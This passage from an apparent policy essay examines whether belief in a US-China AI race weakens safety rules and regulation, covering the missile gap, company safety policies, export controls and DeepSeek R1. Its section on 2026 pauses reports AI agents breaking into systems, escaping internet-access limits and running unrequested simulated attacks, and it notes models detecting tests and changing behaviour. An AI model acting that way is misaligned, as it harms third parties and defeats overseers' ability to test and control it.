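American intelligence also overcorrected after the missile gap. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that estimates in the 1960s showed "a general tendency to underestimate Soviet force levels". Analysts failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. According to a declassified estimate published by The Black Vault, the Soviets had 1,527 ICBM launchers by October 1972, about three times the 500 that had frightened Americans in 1957.

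The original forecasts were still wrong. The Soviets passed 500 launchers in about 1967, roughly five years later than forecast, and the earlier date had made people fear that the United States would soon be defenceless. But anyone who concluded from the missile gap that Soviet threats were always exaggerated would have been wrong about the following decade.

Intelligence can also be accurate. In 1961 the same agencies that had been very wrong about ICBMs were roughly right about medium-range missiles. Their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers didn't change between June and September, and new photographs supported it. They did well because they had much better evidence. For years they had used radar to watch tests of these missiles and had intercepted the missiles' signals, and the Soviets had deployed enough of them to find. Battleships are also hard to hide, and Belfield suggests that intelligence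 may have been accurate in the battleship race of the early 1900s too.

### Whether two cases can show a bias

A reader named Stefan objected in the comments that Belfield had based his advice mainly on two cases that supported his view, the German bomb and the missile gap, and that the opposing cases Belfield mentioned hadn't affected his conclusions. Stefan suggested looking at all the relevant cases to find out whether people generally overestimate their enemies.

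Belfield agreed that two cases chosen because they ended in a mistake can't show how often such mistakes happen. He said he was offering a memorable warning, so that anyone about to join a race would first check whether the other side was racing. Even if only one race in ten is based on a mistake, a cheap check is still a good idea before spending billions of dollars.

But how often such fears have been wrong matters when the check is inconclusive. Suppose thin evidence about a rival could mean either a secret programme or nothing at all. A government could safely wait if it knew from history that such fears were usually false, but not if they were usually true. Belfield gives some reasons to expect overestimates, such as paranoia, caution and an arms industry that gains from fear. These are reasonable, but the Soviet bomb of 1949 shows that governments don't always overestimate. He said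 he would like somebody to research the question.

To measure how often such beliefs have been wrong, a historian would have to choose rivalries without knowing how they turned out, rather than collect famous mistakes, and compare what each side believed at the time with what the other later proved to have. Some mistakes would be hard to classify. The forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs was far too high for 1962 but would have been far too low for 1972. Underestimates may also be easier to notice, since a surprise nuclear test makes headlines, while a government that overestimates its rival may never learn that it was wrong.

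Another commenter, Christian, thought Belfield was judging the Americans with hindsight. In 1957 the Soviets had just beaten the United States to both an ICBM and a satellite, so a large missile force seemed a natural next step. Christian argued that a successful first strike would have been so terrible that preparing for one made sense even if it was unlikely. Belfield agreed that decisions from around 1957 to 1959 were defensible, but he was struck that the build-up continued after the correction in 1961.

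### Why the overestimates lasted

Secrecy made large mistakes possible. Foreigners couldn't visit most of the Soviet Union, and Western agencies had no spies with access to its missile programmes for most of the 1950s. But secrecy alone doesn't explain why the Americans overestimated those programmes, because the Soviets also kept their atomic project secret and the Americans underestimated it.

Khrushchev's boasts partly explain the difference. Before 1949 the Soviets had no successful nuclear test to exaggerate, but after 1957 they had a real missile, and Khrushchev claimed to be mass-producing it. American analysts who believed him had some reason to, since he had told the truth about the missile's first test. A rival that wants respect can therefore help cause an overestimate of its weapons, even if it later regrets what its opponent builds in response.

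Budgets also pushed estimates upward. A large Soviet bomber or missile force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would control. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests, worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas missile. The Army and Navy had reason to estimate low, because money for Air Force missiles could come out of their budgets. Their lower estimates were closer to the truth, but some of Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues called them treasonous.

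Self-interest can't be the whole explanation. The CIA had no missiles to buy, and its estimates were nearly as wrong as the Air Force's. It shared the Air Force's belief that the Soviets wanted a force large enough to threaten the United States. Both had kept that belief after the bomber gap proved false, and without good photographs they could fit almost any evidence to it. As late as September 1961, the Air Force argued that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Khrushchev was behaving aggressively, but he had almost no ICBMs.

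The estimate of Soviet missiles stayed wrong mainly because the Americans had no good way to check it. The CIA could use tail numbers to correct its bomber estimate because attachés could watch the factory in Moscow. It couldn't check the missile estimate until satellites had photographed enough of the country, about four years after the first Soviet missile test.

Americans today can check China's AI far more easily than they could check Soviet missiles in 1957, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models. But those models show what China can do, and the missile gap was largely a mistake about what the Soviets had decided to do. Some of the conditions that sustained that mistake also exist in AI. American companies can gain from fear of China, and Chinese companies attract investors and customers by announcing that they will build superintelligence. Americans who take such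 announcements as proof of a national sprint would be trusting them much as the CIA trusted Khrushchev in 1959.

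## Does belief in a race make developers and lawmakers take less care?

Belief in a race has probably made some developers and lawmakers take less care. Anthropic and OpenAI have made some of their safety rules depend on what competitors do, and American politicians and companies point to China when they argue against AI laws. Politicians mostly talk about China, but companies that hurry are usually worried about other American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work in 2026, though mostly after something had gone badly wrong.

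### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for preventing catastrophes. It described levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever Anthropic's safety procedures couldn't keep up with them.

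Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic now lists precautions it will take whatever other companies do, and stronger ones it thinks the whole industry should take. It says it "cannot commit to following" the stronger ones "unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason for changing its rules is competition. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. But it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed its rules because it expected to face careless rivals, even though none had overtaken it yet. This is unusually direct evidence that a belief about what rivals will do can weaken a safety rule.

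Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It said it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and it complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate". It also doubted that any company could achieve some of the protections alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

A company without competitors would have faced some of these problems too, but it could have delayed a model until the tests were clearer or the security was better. The problems became reasons to drop the promise mainly because Anthropic thought waiting would let others get ahead.

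The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could roughly double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | To delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
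| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No delay, though it will try to copy better precautions if they cost no more |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out. In most of the formal models, close rivals have the strongest reason to cut corners, so Anthropic has promised least in the situation where a promise would matter most. (In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.)

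The change was smaller than some headlines suggested. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections and that the old promise already had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The promise had depended on what competitors did for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

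Williams and Freund also think the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could force a pause. They would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without becoming more open about the risks.

Some people feel misled. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, one critic says Anthropic employees insisted more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If so, the employees were wrong about their own policy or overstated how binding it was, and outsiders have less reason to rely on the next promise.

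### Which rivals Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic refers to "other AI developers" and "competitors", and doesn't name China in the introduction to its policy or the appendix on competitors. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These words could include Chinese companies, but Anthropic's closest competitors are American.

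Fear of China also doesn't easily explain one part of the change. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to security that would stop foreign governments from stealing its models, and only recommends it as an industry standard. A company mainly worried about China would have been reluctant to drop that commitment, because a stolen model could wipe out its lead. Anthropic still plans research into much stronger security.

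But fear of China may have contributed indirectly. Anthropic says that the government now puts competitiveness and growth first, and that there has been little progress on safety at the federal level. Without regulation, a careful company can't count on its competitors to be careful too. If fear of China is part of the reason Washington hasn't regulated AI, it also helped weaken Anthropic's promise, even though Anthropic was probably thinking mostly of American competitors.

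### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has contained a similar clause since April 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and judge that relaxing its rules wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

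A reasonable argument for this clause is that OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help people make weapons if anyone can already download a model that will help them. A Chinese company could trigger the clause by releasing such a model, and so could Google or Meta.

The last condition would also stop two companies that both followed it from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. But one careless company could still lead all the others to become almost as careless. The condition about overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI would judge that risk itself, while it had a commercial reason to find it small.

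### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. People familiar with the tests blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

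OpenAI may be partly right, because computers can run some tests in hours that would take people weeks, but other tests can't be hurried. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models would help someone with dangerous biological work. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Rapid releases can therefore make slow tests less useful even if nobody shortens the tests.

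Short tests are also becoming easier to pass for the wrong reasons. Rendall and colleagues report that the most capable models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Testers need time to notice this and try something else, although more time alone doesn't solve the problem.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported a clearer example of a rival's effect in September 2024. It said OpenAI had given its safety staff nine days to test GPT-4o because executives wanted to launch it before Google, another California company, held its annual developer conference. If the report is accurate, the staff would probably have had more time had Google held its conference a month later.

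Safety work needs computing power as well as time. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control superhuman AI. *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that OpenAI broke this promise, and the company disbanded the team in 2024. Competition may have been the reason, since the same chips could train and run products, but a company with no competitors might also have preferred to use them for something it could sell.

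Tests can be rushed for reasons other than a race. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished some evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the interval between rounds of tests to six months so that its staff wouldn't have to rush, but this also meant that a dangerous new ability could go unnoticed for longer.

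### China as an argument against AI laws

China appears much more often in arguments about legislation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes an argument it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that a country should win first and make rules later, because every month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from regulation. If two governments reason this way, each has a reason to remove its own rules when the other does, and both end up less safe.

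In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could damage America's competitiveness and national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In 2023 Dario Amodei warned Congress that AI could pose extremely grave threats to national security within two to three years, but he also argued that pausing American development would hand power to the country's adversaries.

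Companies use the same argument when safety isn't the issue. In notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri cites, Mark Zuckerberg warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. *Against racing to AGI* reports that OpenAI has used competition with China to oppose restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material. A company that uses China to argue against so many different rules would probably oppose most of them anyway, because they cost it money.

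Politicians may be more sincere, but believing in a race doesn't force them to oppose regulation. In his farewell address, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and warned that without safeguards AI could create new threats. His administration had acted on both concerns. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that China might get ahead, and wanted the United States to regulate AI partly so that China wouldn't set the rules.

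Abiri finds a milder form of the same reasoning in Beijing. The Chinese government dropped a licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI because it wanted to support the industry. But it kept security assessments and strict controls on political content, which suggests it was not willing to give up everything for speed.

Abiri's evidence about politics is mostly speeches, official documents and company submissions. It shows that people often cite China when arguing against regulation, but not how many votes the argument has changed. Some legislators would have opposed the same laws anyway, because they dislike regulation or because an AI company employs many people in their state.

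### Would regulation cost America the race?

Abiri argues that the case for deregulation holds only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down significantly, and getting ahead with few safeguards makes a country safer overall.

Abiri disputes the first assumption using results from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. He argues that a lead that disappears within months isn't worth a permanent loss of safety.

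Chatbot Arena mostly measures which answers people like, so it is weak evidence of who is closer to AGI, but more recent comparisons also put China only months behind. Abiri is therefore probably right that leads in AI are short. But a short lead also makes delay more frightening to people who believe in the dominance doctrine and think a few months could decide everything. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a temporary lead were decisive.

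He is less convincing when he argues that good regulation need not slow companies down. One of his examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This example compares a well-run regulator with a badly run one, so it isn't evidence that drug companies would be slower with no regulator at all.

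Abiri also cites a British programme that lets financial companies try out new products under supervision. Companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others, but they may have been better companies to begin with. Another study he cites found a much smaller gain in funding, about 15%.

Abiri's Chinese example makes regulation look more burdensome. He notes that a security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months, to show that Chinese companies face regulation too. That is true and often forgotten in Washington, but six months is a long delay when the gap between the two countries is about as long. Most of the leading Chinese models later took only weeks to pass, so much of ERNIE Bot's delay may have come from setting up a new system.

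Some safety rules slow AI development, and it would be better to admit this and ask whether they are worth the delay. A rule that a company must publish its safety plans might take a few employees a few weeks to meet. A rule that it must prove a model safe before training it could take years to meet, or could stop the training altogether. People who fear China have much less reason to oppose the first rule than the second.

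Abiri's doubts about the third assumption are more persuasive. A country that hurries to build AI that can attack computer systems or help make biological weapons is also vulnerable to that AI, especially if others can steal or copy the model a few months later. For the sacrifice to make sense, the country would have to gain more from a few months' lead than it lost by bringing the danger on sooner.

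### What lawmakers did

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said America needed in order to stay ahead of China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Senators' other concerns, including protecting children and the rights of states, outweighed the argument about China in this case.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department group to challenge them in court. The order described the United States as in a race with its adversaries and said American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

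States legislated anyway. California had passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York finalised its own, the RAISE Act, in 2026. The New York law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Anthropic says both laws require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

Other governments tightened some AI rules and loosened others. In July 2026, China brought in rules for AI services that imitate human companions, according to the *South China Morning Post*. The same month, the European Union postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 or August 2028 but added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to the *National Law Review*.

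These laws show that talk of a race doesn't stop all regulation. But the American ones mostly require companies to explain what they are doing, which takes little time. So these laws don't show whether lawmakers would vote for a rule that made American companies wait six months while Chinese ones carried on.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This shows that an AI company can favour binding rules while it still has Chinese competitors. The call doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's earlier warnings about state laws, since a single national law could replace those laws.

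### Experiments and games

The evidence so far comes from real decisions, which usually have several causes. Experiments can separate those causes by randomly varying the information people receive. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019).

Zhang and Dafoe had some people read a nationalist message about competition with China in AI. Others read about the dangers of an arms race or about humanity's common interests, and a control group read nothing. They then asked everyone whether the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. The nationalist message made little difference. The warning about an arms race had a clearer effect, reducing support for more investment in military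 AI.

This counts slightly against the idea that talk of a race easily changes minds. But many Americans may already have believed the nationalist message, and one short text is much weaker than years of speeches and headlines. The survey was also about military investment and took place before most people had used a chatbot. A voter's opinion of military AI is weak evidence of how long an engineer will test a model when a competitor is about to release a better one.

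Simulation games come closer to such decisions. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and AI companies and choose what to research, whom to work with and how much to spend on safety. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues conclude from 43 games that races tended to be destabilising and that international cooperation was very important for avoiding catastrophe.

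The games show how easily informed people can persuade themselves to race once they face a rival. But the designers decided how dangerous AI would be in the games, so a disaster there isn't independent evidence that a real race would end in one. They also didn't compare players who believed in a race with similar players who didn't. The experiment in which players took more risks after falling behind was better controlled, but it changed their position in the race rather than their beliefs about it.

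A better experiment would ask AI developers or officials to make the same decision about releasing a model. Some would hear that their closest rival was a month behind, and others that it was two years behind. The researchers would also vary whether the rival was American or Chinese. They could measure how much more testing each group asked for.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work that they would otherwise have continued.

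| What went wrong | What the company stopped |
|---|---|
| In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Cyber tests by outsiders, and some of its riskier training for several weeks |
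| On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access | Training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models |
| In internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given | The public release planned for October |

OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported the 20 September incident, though the Associated Press connected the pause that followed with earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

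These pauses show that an AI company can stop while its competitors carry on. OpenAI held back its new model even though Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic waited for a law or for a promise from China before pausing. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

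But most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI had already broken into somebody's computers or escaped its limits. By then the companies had selfish reasons to stop, since an AI agent that attacks other companies can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone gives a company much less reason to pause and risk falling behind, so the pauses don't show that competitive pressure is weak.

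The early pauses were also short. A two-week pause would take up about an eighth of a four-month lead over the best open models, and America would lose less because other American companies kept working. Someone who feared China could support such a pause without much worry. A six-month pause by every American company would be harder to support. Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down together suggests that he, too, thought there was a limit to what one company could do alone.

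OpenAI also kept releasing models between pauses. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and it began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI did take some precautions, as the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. But according to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute later reported that in 29.2% of test runs, an early version of Astra with those protections switched off carried out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for. Waiting a few more weeks to release the model would have been more cautious.

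OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint, because the company acted on a test result before the public could use the model. It gave up a release that might have helped it compete with Anthropic and Google. But it made this decision after two months of embarrassing incidents, while a US senator was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Without the incidents and the investigation, OpenAI might have released the model despite the same test results.

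## Can talk of a race bring one about?

Talk of a race can help start one, and it probably has in computer chips. The US government restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because it feared what China would do with AI, and the restrictions gave China a much stronger reason to make its own. There is far less evidence that American talk has pushed Beijing into a race to AGI. Many of the people who warn most forcefully about an AGI race benefit from doing so, though they may still be right.

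### How a false belief can become true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour can ruin a healthy bank. Depositors hear that the bank is about to fail, they all take out their money, and it fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A race to AGI could start in a similar way:

1. Americans wrongly come to believe that China is racing to build AGI, and say that the United States must win.
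2. The US government acts on this belief, for instance by cutting off China's supply of chips.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants to keep their country weak, and they speed up.
4. Americans take this as proof that they were right all along.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold. This would be a security dilemma that began with a mistaken belief that China was already racing. The mistake would then be very hard to detect, because by that point China really would be racing.

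China might have acted as it did even if the United States had not acted first, so the order of events alone isn't enough to show that talk of a race brought one about. Better evidence would be a Chinese decision that came soon after an American one, was aimed at it, and would have made little sense without it.

Talk also has to be separated from action, since Chinese leaders would notice an export ban even if no American had ever used the word "race". The best evidence about words alone is an anecdote in Transformer. Samm Sacks, a China expert at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one remark, reported second-hand, but it describes a real harm from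 the language.

### The plans of 2016 and 2017

In October 2016 the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a plan for AI research. The research plan noted that the United States no longer published the most papers on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. But neither document called for a race with China, and both were mainly about research, regulation and the public good.

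China's State Council published its own AI plan in July 2017, observing that the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to become more competitive and protect their security, and were issuing strategies for it. Chinese officials therefore saw AI as a competition.

China would probably have produced a national AI plan around 2017 even without the White House reports. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game with enormous prestige in China. It beat China's best player, Ke Jie, two months before the State Council released its plan. Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, five months before the White House reports. The reports may still have influenced the wording or timing of the 2017 plan.

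The American reaction to the Chinese plan is easier to trace. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, which later reported that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Abiri notes that in October 2018 Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Americans who already saw the 2017 plan as a challenge could easily take this as confirmation.

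But Xi had another reason to worry about core technologies. That April, the United States had banned American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken US sanctions, and ZTE had almost collapsed. Any government would have been alarmed to learn that Washington could do this to one of its largest companies.

Americans may also have read too much into the 2017 plan, which aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely puts that target at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. A commercial forecast for 2030 put the Chinese industry at $155 billion and the American one at $224 billion. Lovely concludes that China had normal ambitions for a growing industry.

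This comparison is a little unfair, because a target that looked modest in 2024, after ChatGPT, may have been very ambitious in 2017. The size of an industry is also a poor guide to how capable its best models will be. Still, Lovely is right that building superintelligence was not a stated goal of the plan.

### Export controls and China's own chips

The chip controls came from a theory that AI would get much better as developers used more computing power. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire recalls that the Biden administration expected this in 2021 and 2022. If the theory was right, whoever controlled the chips would control the pace of AI progress. According to The Cairo Review, officials first worried about the misuse of AI in general and later focused on China.

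The official reason for the controls was narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, said they restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". A government could want to restrict those chips without believing in AGI, so the controls aren't purely a product of the race narrative.

| American step | Chinese response |
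|---|---|
| **October 2022:** limits on advanced chips and the equipment to make them | A complaint to the World Trade Organization that December, and limits on exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 |
| **December 2024:** further limits on equipment and on memory chips for AI | A ban on sales of both metals to the United States the next day |
| **November 2026:** limits on renting chips abroad | A threat of countermeasures the next day |

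Chipmakers need gallium and germanium, and China produces most of the world's supply. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes China's 2023 limits on exporting them as retaliation for American policy. China's December 2024 ban on exports is even clearer evidence of retaliation, because it came within a day of new American export controls and applied only to the United States.

It is harder to say how far the controls caused China's effort to make its own AI chips. China already wanted to depend less on foreign chips, and had set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. But Chinese AI companies had little reason to share that aim while they could buy better chips from Nvidia. The controls gave them a reason, because they could no longer be sure that they would still be able to buy those chips a year later.

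By 2025 the Chinese government was itself discouraging the use of American chips. That summer it summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips made for China contained hidden ways to track or disable them, which Nvidia denied. The Australian university UTS (2025) predicted that Beijing would keep Nvidia out of government purchases and push harder for self-sufficiency. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised "unconventional measures" for chips.

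The controls also changed how Chinese companies build models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its best-known models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first American limits, and that Chinese developers put more effort into using computing power efficiently. Phenomenal World argues that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

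DeepSeek's chief executive seems to disagree. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, a supporter of the controls quoted him as saying, "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The two views are compatible, because a shortage of chips can make engineers more inventive and still leave them worse off than if they had plenty.

#### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies got around the limits by renting American chips in other countries. In January 2025, a guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* said ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

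The US government tried to close this route on 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Elon Musk's Memphis data centre started with more than 100 times as many. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report on how the chips are used.

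China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In June the ministry had made much the same complaint about another attempt to close loopholes, so these statements don't show that China had become angrier.

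The United States restricts chips, China finds another way to get them, and the United States restricts that too. This looks like a spiral. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls it a "snowball effect" and expects a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. But any government would be tempted to tighten a ban that people were evading, so the November rule may show only that Washington wanted its existing controls to work.

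American politics is another explanation for the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was too slow to restrict chips, and a senior Democratic senator had accused it of undermining national security. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese academic Chen Hong also blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles".

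Despite the dispute, the two presidents met three days later. They hugged at the airport and spoke of stable relations, as Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xi said both sides should manage their differences and prevent escalation, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. Leaders can interrupt a spiral if they want something else from each other, such as trade.

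China has mostly responded to the export controls by developing its own chips and restricting exports of metals, and nobody has shown that the controls led it to seek AGI. But they could make a later race easier to start. If China learns to make enough advanced chips, the US will lose its main way of slowing a Chinese push for AGI.

### The "Sputnik moment" of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Anyone could download R1, and it was much cheaper to use than o1.

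DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million. Many people took this as the cost of the whole project, although DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call.

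The comparison with Sputnik is misleading in one respect. In 1957 the Soviet Union did something the United States had not yet managed, whereas R1 showed that a Chinese company could follow closely. That was still important news for anyone who thought China was years behind.

People disagreed about how the United States should respond to R1. David Sacks used it to defend deregulation. Dario Amodei argued in an essay that it made export controls more important, and wrote that democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". Nvidia pointed out that DeepSeek had used chips that complied with US export rules. Each had held a similar view before R1, so it seems to have given them new arguments without changing their opinions.

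Several of the decisions that people associate with R1 came too early for it to have caused them.

| Date in 2025 | US decision | Could R1 have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| **13 January** | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip sales worldwide | No, it came a week before R1 |
| **20 January** | Trump revoked Biden's order on AI | Very unlikely, as R1 came out the same day |
| **21 January** | Trump announced the Stargate data centres | No, the companies had planned them for months |
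| **23 January** | Trump ordered the AI Action Plan | Unlikely, as the public alarm came days later |
| **April** | Nvidia needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip | Quite possibly |
| **May** | A warning against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips | Perhaps in part, though Washington had feared Huawei for years |

The decision to restrict the H20 is the best candidate for a real effect. Nvidia had designed the chip for China, and it was well suited to running models like R1, so DeepSeek's success gave Washington a new reason to restrict it. But in May the administration said it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports, and in July it reversed the H20 decision. If R1 had started a spiral of restrictions, the government would probably not have loosened two of its main ones within six months.

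R1 may have had more influence on how politicians talked. Another article from UTS (2025) describes a Senate hearing on 8 May called "Winning the AI Race", where lawmakers worried that America's lead was shrinking fast. The Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Politicians from both parties had talked like this for years, though, so R1 probably made a familiar message more urgent.

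There is also no good evidence that American race talk produced R1. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its early work, and its founder had wanted to build AGI from the start. The Chinese government took much more interest after R1's release. DeepSeek's founder attended a meeting between Xi and leading business owners in February, and in April Xi told the Politburo to win the advantage in AI. Xi may have been responding to American alarm, but DeepSeek's success could just as easily have encouraged him.

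### Who promotes the story

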